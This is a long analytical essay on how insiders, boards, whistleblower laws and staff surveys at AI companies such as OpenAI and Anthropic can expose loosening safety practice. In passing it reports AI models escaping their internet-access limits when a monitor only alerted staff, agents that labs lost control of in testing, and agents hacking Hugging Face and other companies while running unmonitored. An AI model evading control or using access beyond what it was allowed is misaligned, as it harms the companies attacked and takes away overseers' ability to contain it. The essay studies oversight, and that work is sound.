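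David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet ifanr adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, and that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of managing risk in the financial system.

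Robinson also objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's policy of releasing a model, finding the problems and fixing them. He argued that this guarantees regular failures, which grow as the models do. One of his examples was a model in training that got around its limits on internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted the staff.

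OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training of its most advanced models until more safeguards were in place, according to Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). It had also recently delayed the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. The delay is evidence that safety sometimes takes priority over launches. But OpenAI's reply did not address whether staff have enough time before the launches that go ahead, which was Robinson's main complaint about practice.

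Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left about three months before publishing an open letter in late November. Zarkesh (2026), *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how good intentions could loosen safety practice. If employees believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then to compromise on safety to do so. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

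Zarkesh gives two examples of policies that gave way under competition. One is the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause. The other concerns zero data retention, under which an AI company does not store what a customer's users type or what the model answers. Anthropic had decided to end it and then changed its mind. But most of the letter is about strategy, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he also came to regard his earlier view of Altman as "far too cynical". His praise for Anthropic and criticism of his own earlier bias make him harder to dismiss as a bitter former employee.

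People who still work at the companies have mostly spoken anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

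OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company denied that staff were worried. The Axios report is partly reassuring because people inside the companies were evidently still arguing about the risks.

### How much an insider's account is worth

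Someone at a large company will usually be alarmed about safety, whatever its safety practice is like. Suppose a company with sound practice averages three public resignations over safety a year, and one where practice is seriously eroding averages nine. If resignations occur at random, the chance of at least one in a year is 95% at the sound company and more than 99.9% at the eroding one. A regulator that put the chance of erosion at 10% should therefore raise it only to about 10.5% on learning that somebody resigned in protest. It can learn much more from what the person describes.

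First-hand detail is valuable mainly because other people can check it, which they could not do with a general complaint that OpenAI was careless. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft disputed this at first, then investigated further and confirmed it.

Several accounts are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, and many of the two dozen sources may have sat in the same meetings or read the same alarming test report. Their number is also weak evidence of how common their view is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% were deeply worried, a reporter looking for two dozen sources would still have 100 people to choose from.

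People who speak out usually give something up, and they seldom leave a good job to spread a claim they think is false. But it can be hard to tell how much they are giving up. ifanr reports that online commenters demanded that departing AI researchers disclose how much stock they held and had sold. Someone who is already rich risks less by resigning, but if he still holds shares, he also loses money when his warning frightens investors. One defender of Robinson argued that even if only people with money can afford to speak, that doesn't make what they say false.

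Agreement from current staff is especially informative because they know what is happening now and have more to lose. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

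| | Robinson on OpenAI | Coxon on OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand detail | High: oversaw 12 launch reports and describes who worked there | Low: worked at both companies, but mostly describes attitudes |
| Independence | Some examples come from OpenAI's own incident reports | Those who agreed with him work in the same company |
| Cost to the speaker | Gave up a senior safety role | Resigned weeks before Anthropic hoped to list its shares |
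| Agreement from people who stayed | None by name on the pace of launches | Two team leaders, on the danger and on the reasons companies keep building |

Coxon's claims about strategy are therefore well supported, but the account offers little evidence that safety practice has loosened. Hubinger confirmed that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, which is alarming but may always have been true. An inspector could check much more of Robinson's account, by asking how many days the testers had before each of the 12 launches and how many odd results they left unexplained, and by triggering a false alarm to see whether the automatic shutdown works.

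Outside evidence supports part of what Robinson says. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told journalists that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without their usual safeguards. Chan did not tie this to a specific incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar admissions. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies. Turning off some safeguards can be legitimate, since testers may want to know what a model can do without them, but it is much harder to defend when there is no other reliable way to contain the model.

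Other employees' silence is hard to interpret. Those who think the launches are careful have little reason to say so publicly, so public testimony leans towards alarm. But those who share Robinson's concerns may also keep quiet, to protect their jobs or because of agreements that restrict what they can say. Just before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, argued that the public needed to know what kind of information it was before judging such a drastic step. Whatever the information was, the departures gave colleagues a reason to hesitate before speaking up. A director can learn some of what employees don't say publicly by privately asking several testers the same questions, including some testers whom management did not choose.

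### Powers that boards and managers have now

OpenAI's board has more formal options than it had in 2023. In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left that September, when the committee became independent and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

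The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee in October 2025, when they set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring as a more conventional company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's rules would otherwise allow the release. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can observe its meetings and receive its safety information.

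The last of these powers matters most here because it lets the committee stop a release without showing that a model has crossed a threshold. If several testers told Kolter that they had no time to investigate strange results, the committee could delay the launch to give them time. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. If companies published the number of such interventions, outsiders would at least know whether the power was being used.

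Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly, through the company's board. Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company could elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly change the company. The trustees can choose directors who care about safety, but they can't veto a particular launch. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it limits the trustees' independence when investors feel most strongly.

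Whether any of these people hear bad news in time depends on who receives staff reports. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and required a way to take a report to a director if it concerned that officer's own conduct. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. His position gave the role influence, but it also meant that the person who received complaints about rushed safety work shared responsibility for the research under time pressure. It would be safer to let staff take any serious concern to a director, even if it doesn't involve the officer's conduct.

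Managers can do a good deal without waiting for the board. At Pellworth, the head of testing could have the right to delay a launch by three days without having to predict what the extra work would find. If the chief executive overruled the delay, the directors would receive both sides' reasons before the launch. This would do little harm when a concern proved unfounded, and it would give the directors a record of how the company treats people who ask for more time. OpenAI's directors had no such record in 2023 and had to rely heavily on screenshots from one executive.

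### Two responses on 30 November 2026

On the same day, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed quite different ways to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, as an experiment.

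Anthropic's training delay is about as clear an example as AI companies have given of acting on judgment before a measurement required it, but it is a small one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei's essay that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its decision did not oblige rivals to stop.

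Six weeks of security work could still make a model harder to steal, even if the model arrives only three days later than it would have. The weakness is that Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide whether the work is good enough to resume. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the security and alignment teams had asked for and whether they had got it by January.

In OpenAI's proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed a measure called perplexity, from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which would give outsiders a number to go by.

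Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. If it gave the pieces that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a model that gave four successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options at each step. A model that gave each piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would specify how low a model's perplexity may fall before the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

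Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking, while its score for predicting ordinary text might barely change. Zarkesh similarly argues that perplexity after pretraining is only a very rough guide to the harm a model could do, because later training and safety filters also affect that harm.

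Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Zarkesh suspects that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on perplexity, and that Anthropic may struggle to separate sound objections to such a limit from its wish to stay ahead. He still thinks OpenAI published its figures in good faith, because AI companies guard such numbers closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would do the same.

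Like the European Union's risk tiers, perplexity describes the model and not the people testing it, but a regulator could still use it to decide when to investigate. The regulator might, for instance, interview a company's testers whenever a new model passed an agreed score, with the release decision depending on what they said. A company would then gain less by gaming the score, particularly if the regulator could also visit at other times. Despite Kaplan's objections, Anthropic published its own perplexity figures, and he offered to work with OpenAI on better measures.

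## Whistleblowing: the law, the record and its limits

A regulator that wants to interview testers has to know which company to visit and what to ask. An employee who reports a problem can tell it both, and whistleblower laws are meant to protect people who do. But most of these laws protect only reports that somebody has broken the law, though some also cover reports of a specific danger. A gradual loosening of safety practice often involves neither, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

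### What an employee in California may report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees of frontier AI developers who report that their company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

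If Pellworth were in California and earned more than $500 million a year, the Act's strictest rules would apply. An employee could then report only some of Pellworth's changes over four releases as violations.

| Change at Pellworth | Violation of SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Testing time falls from six weeks to one | No, because the framework never set a minimum |
| Some tests run on near-final models | Probably, because the framework requires tests on the final version |
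| The safety team "advises on" launches instead of approving them | No, if Pellworth publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Pellworth calls that edit a clarification | Only if this is materially misleading and Pellworth did not reasonably believe it |
| Nobody follows up odd results | No, unless Pellworth has promised or claimed to do so |

The loss of time for investigation may matter more than anything else in the table, but it is among the hardest to report as a violation and no easier to report as a danger. The tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the odd results point to a catastrophic risk, and she can't tell what they point to because nobody has investigated them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, warns that a bar this high and hard to calculate may discourage people from coming forward.

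SB 53 still improves on what came before by making it illegal for a large developer not to follow its own framework, so staff can now report a broken safety promise as a breach of the law. How much this helps depends on what the company promised. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and an employee can hardly report a company for failing to do something it only said it might consider. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less risk of being reported by its own staff than one with a precise framework.

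The protection also depends on a person's job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation, but only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks the term probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it much more narrowly. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An early California Assembly analysis described a bill that covered "employees and contractors", but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

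Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This should bring directors the bad news that managers usually filter out. But Pellworth tests its fourth model for one week, so a report from that week could easily reach the directors only after the launch. LawAI adds that companies may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

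An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak when deciding whether to do so. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

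Nobody outside the government can yet say how often people use the law. The attorney general is due to publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports each year from 2027. The best-known allegation under SB 53 so far came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

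California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI suggests what inside information could add. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the break-in at Hugging Face on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. No court has ruled on these claims. But if an attorney general with subpoena powers struggles to learn what happened, a tester who can say which policy the company broke, and when, is valuable.

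*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Employees' reports can help with those checks, but only if someone qualified reads them. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger if the company has broken no law.

### Europe, New York and Congress

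The European Union's law may fit gradual loosening better. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. A tester could argue that Pellworth's exception form, with its single tick box, defeats the purpose of assessing risk even if the company completes every required step. No court has ruled on that argument for AI, and the tester would still have to connect the form to a particular duty in the AI Act.

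The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who work in the same field. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for reports in November 2025. People can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous even when they answer follow-up questions. Those questions are useful for soft information, because an official can ask what a vague first message meant. But the Directive works through national laws, so it would protect a tester in Pellworth's Dublin office but generally not her colleague in San Francisco.

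California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law fills much of the gap. That law protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can be enough. An AI worker who fears a danger that would kill twenty people has better protection in New York than in California, even though California has a specific law for AI whistleblowers.

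Congress has several proposals to protect AI whistleblowers but has not passed any into law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. The bill would protect AI staff nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The amendment would extend these protections to contractors.

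Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and at least one case involved something close to a gradual loosening of safety practice. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. She said a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and accidents there had increased. The government fired her. A federal appeals court sided with her in 2010, and she won her job back in 2011. Her case suggests that a court can treat thinning staff as a specific danger if the employee names the place, the shortfall and the harm. But the case took more than six years, and few AI testers could cite a rise in accidents as she did.

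### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk. After the report, Sam Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and promised to change the paperwork. The company then told former staff that it would not enforce the ban on criticism.

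These agreements made former employees' silence even harder to interpret, because outsiders could not know how many had signed. The company could say it never enforced the threat, but people with most of their savings in OpenAI shares had good reason not to test it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (covered for TIME in Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism.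 They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

SB 53 grants part of this. A contract can no longer stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the Act with requiring companies to inform staff of their rights. But SB 53 doesn't protect staff who go public, and it gives no independent expert body a role in receiving reports.

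Companies have also written their own policies. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, which included an anonymous hotline. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. These promises are useful, particularly where the law offers no protection, but the company that makes them usually also decides whether an employee's conduct is covered.

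ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust, after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

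Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that if OpenAI can suddenly dismiss people for conduct it treated as normal a month earlier, nobody there knows what is allowed. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, and that Balesni said OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without disclosing the same information again.

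Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute reveals a gap in the law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to an outside evaluator, even one the company has invited in. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*), but their letter does not change employees' legal rights.

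### What happened in other industries

The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They traced who first exposed 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of the detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), even though auditors and the SEC had a formal duty to look.

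Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where those who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees whom the researchers could name had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary complainant, because the sample consists of major scandals and excludes people who raised a problem privately with a manager and got it fixed.

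Surveys of ordinary employees give very different rates of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of corporate ethics officers, found that 44% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. Employers are unlikely to have become that much more vindictive in three years, so differences in how the surveys define and ask about retaliation may explain part of the increase. Even a rate of 44% is high enough to deter a cautious person from reporting.

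Legal protection has often failed in practice. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, partly to protect employees who report fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, an investigation by OSHA, which later left the complaint about *Titan* uninvestigated. Moberly found that officials often rejected cases on narrow points of law, such as whether the Act covered that employer. AI staff in California could have the same trouble showing that they are covered employees.

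Reports can change companies even when the person who made them loses. Jaron Wilde (2017) compared companies whose employees had complained of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct with similar companies that had no such complaint. Over the next two years, the companies with complaints became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax. The study was observational, and companies with unusually bad records might have improved anyway, although the comparison group makes that explanation less likely.

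Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million records of internal reports from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more (by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. The extra reports did not necessarily prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may simply have staff who trust the hotline. Either way, a director should not take a busy hotline as proof of a bad company, for the same reason that a rise in reported near misses can be good news.

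All these results are probably too optimistic for gradual loosening of safety practice. Accounting fraud breaks a known rule, and investigators can check it against bank records. A tester who thinks her team has slowly stopped asking hard questions has less evidence to show. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also studied only frauds that came to light, so their 17% is a share of detected frauds. It doesn't measure how many frauds employees knew about but didn't report, as most people didn't in the experiment with the unethical study.

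### False reports, leaks and damaged trust

Some reports are wrong, and some come from people with a grievance. In NAVEX's benchmark for 2023, the median company substantiated about 45% of reports. The rest were not necessarily false, since investigators may have found too little evidence. Many hotline reports also concern disputes between colleagues rather than safety. Even so, a regulator that treated every report as proven would often be unfair. A credible report can still justify an inquiry, which needs much weaker evidence than a halt.

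The concern about self-interest is harder to dismiss. An employee who expects a bad review could file a safety report first and then call any discipline retaliation, and SB 53's high standard of proof would make the company hesitate to act. Motives are especially hard to determine in a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. An outsider can't settle such a dispute from the timing alone. SB 53 does allow a company to discipline someone for unrelated conduct. It offers no reward for reporting, which removes one motive for inventing a danger but also removes the incentive that seems to have worked in healthcare.

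Leaks are a more serious concern in AI than in most industries. A document that proves a company ignored a biological risk could also help someone exploit it, and a rival or a foreign government would pay well for details of how a leading model works. SB 53 deals with this by limiting who may receive a report. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and before passing one on, officials must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. With these protections in place, secrecy is not a good enough reason for a company to oppose this oversight by the state, though the company has a much stronger case against an employee who sends technical files to a journalist.

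Reporting can also damage trust within a team. OpenAI defended the three dismissals by saying that it needed "a high degree of trust" to do its work. If researchers fear that a colleague will forward their half-formed doubts to the attorney general, they may stop writing them down, and the company will lose the informal discussion that catches mistakes early. The dismissed researchers also appeal to trust, arguing that people close to the risks need to work with each other and with outsiders in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways". Both may be right, because staff can fear their colleagues as well as their managers. A company can reduce both fears by writing down what employees may share with whom, and by answering internal reports quickly enough that few people want to take them outside the company.

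### A tester's choices at Pellworth

In the one week of testing for Pellworth's fourth release, a tester logs twelve odd results and has time to investigate three. One of the required tests was again run on a near-final model.

She should begin with a dated record of the nine results she could not examine, how long each would take, and who decided not to wait. She should also note which sentence of the framework requires tests on the final model. The record is safest on the company's own systems. SB 53 protects certain disclosures but gives no right to copy confidential files, and taking them home would give Pellworth a separate reason to dismiss her.

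Next she can raise the matter with her manager or a colleague who has authority to investigate. She will have stronger protection if she reports the missing test on the final model, which is probably a violation, than if she complains only that the testing was rushed. She can include the shortage of time in the same report as evidence of why the rule matters. She can use the anonymous channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the Act protects her against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Her managers may also be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report, because few people know about those nine results.

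If the launch is days away, she could write to a director instead of waiting for the quarterly summary. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee. That probably includes a director, but the Act doesn't list directors there and no court has settled the point. She could ask the board to compare the first version of the framework with what happened this week. A director can do that without knowing how to test a model. If Pellworth has an outside evaluator, she should get written confirmation of what she may share before discussing the results with the evaluator.

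She doesn't have to try any of this before going to the authorities. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause and reports to California's attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The attorney general can seek a fine if Pellworth has violated its own framework. She should keep proof that her report arrived and ask who is handling it, since neither the attorney general's hotline nor SB 53 guarantees her confidentiality or a deadline for a reply. In Dublin she could go to the AI Office or an Irish authority, and the Directive normally requires a national authority to give her feedback within three months.

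Going public is the riskiest choice for her. SB 53 does not explicitly protect it, even when the danger is imminent. The EU's Directive protects it when she has already reported to an authority that did not act in time, when she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or when reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. If she worked in San Francisco and told a newspaper that Pellworth allowed one week for testing and left nine results unexplained, Pellworth could probably fire her for breaching confidentiality, even if what she said was true.

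## Surveys, interviews and resident observers

Asking people reaches many who would not come forward on their own, such as a tester who would never go to a newspaper but might fill in an anonymous questionnaire or talk to an outsider with a desk in the same building. A director can also use the answers to find out whether one person's complaint is typical. But people choose what to reveal, and their employer often influences who asks the questions and who answers them.

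### What staff surveys predict

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure an organisation's safety climate, meaning what employees think it really expects of them when safety conflicts with other goals. They might ask workers how much they agree that their supervisor still cares about safety rules when a job is running late.

*Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and three colleagues, combined the results of 90 studies. When researchers averaged survey answers within each work group, groups with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one). For individuals' own views of the climate, the correlation was only −0.14. If a regulator picked the fifty groups with the worst climate out of a hundred, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that about 31 of them were also among the fifty with the most accidents,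 compared with 25 by chance. A correlation of −0.14 would mean about 27. A survey can therefore help a regulator decide where to visit first, but the correlation is too weak to show whether a particular group is safe.

*Safety at Work* (2011), by Jennifer Nahrgang, Frederick Morgeson and David Hofmann, covered 203 samples and more than 186,000 people. Of the resources an employer can give its staff, a supportive environment was most consistently linked to safety across industries. That category includes leadership and help from colleagues as well as safety climate.

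Many studies of this kind ask about safety climate and past injuries at the same time, so they can't show whether a poor climate led to the accidents or the accidents led people to rate the climate poorly. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated the two and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. A bad score therefore partly reflects past accidents, which makes it less useful as an early warning.

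These studies mostly count ordinary workplace injuries, the same measure that reassured BP's executives before the Texas City explosion. A study of American nuclear plants by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) comes closer to what an AI regulator would want to know. It surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 plants, nearly all of the plants in the country, and compared their answers with measures of how well each plant ran, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Plants with better safety culture tended to perform better in the same year, but the evidence that safety culture predicted the following year's performance was more tentative. With only 63 plants, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 could easily be due to chance. None of the plants had a serious accident, so the study can't show whether a survey would have predicted one.

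In late 2004, consultants from a firm called Telos surveyed more than a thousand people at the Texas City refinery and interviewed over a hundred. They reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where the notion "I could die today" was so real for so many hourly workers. The explosion came two months later. This is a single case, and nobody has counted the equally grim reports about refineries that did not explode. Still, the interviews let managers ask workers what they were afraid of, which a score could not do.

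At an AI company, the people who know most about safety testing may be a tiny share of the staff. If Pellworth had 400 employees, and 390 rated its safety at 4.3 out of 5 while its ten testers rated it at 1.5, the company could truthfully report an average of 4.2. Reporting the testers' answers separately would solve that problem, but in a group of ten, managers might guess who wrote what. An outside body could hold the answers and give the board only the testers' overall view. The survey would also miss testers who had already resigned, unless somebody wrote to them too.

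No AI company appears to have published a representative survey of its staff about safety practice. A questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about such practice, but OpenAI answered it as a company, listing METR and Apollo Research among the outside testers of its o3 model. An employee could also have said whether the testing felt rushed.

One of Anthropic's staff surveys about what its models can do shows how a company can influence the answers without meaning to. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five thought that it already could, or had an even chance of doing so within three months. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of a different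 threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. The corrections may all have been right, but Anthropic asked only the people with the inconvenient answer to reconsider, and they knew their employer was asking. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report from the same month.

### Soft intelligence in English hospitals

Managers can also learn about safety from corridor conversations, visits and stray remarks. In *Beyond metrics?* (2015), Graham Martin, Lorna McKee and Mary Dixon-Woods studied this in England's National Health Service through 107 interviews with senior managers and clinicians. They use the term "soft intelligence" for seeking out and interpreting information that is hard to classify or count. Almost everyone they interviewed valued it, especially for problems that official figures might obscure.

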